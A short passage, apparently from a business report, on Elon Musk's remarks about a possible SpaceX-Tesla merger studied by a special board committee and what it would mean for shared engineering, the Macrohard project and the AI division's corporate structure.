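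On the October call, Musk said that merging SpaceX with Tesla would be a "good idea" and that the two boards had set up a special committee to study it (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*). A merger would make it easier for the companies to share engineers and projects such as Macrohard, but it would also be the AI division's second change of corporate structure in about a year.
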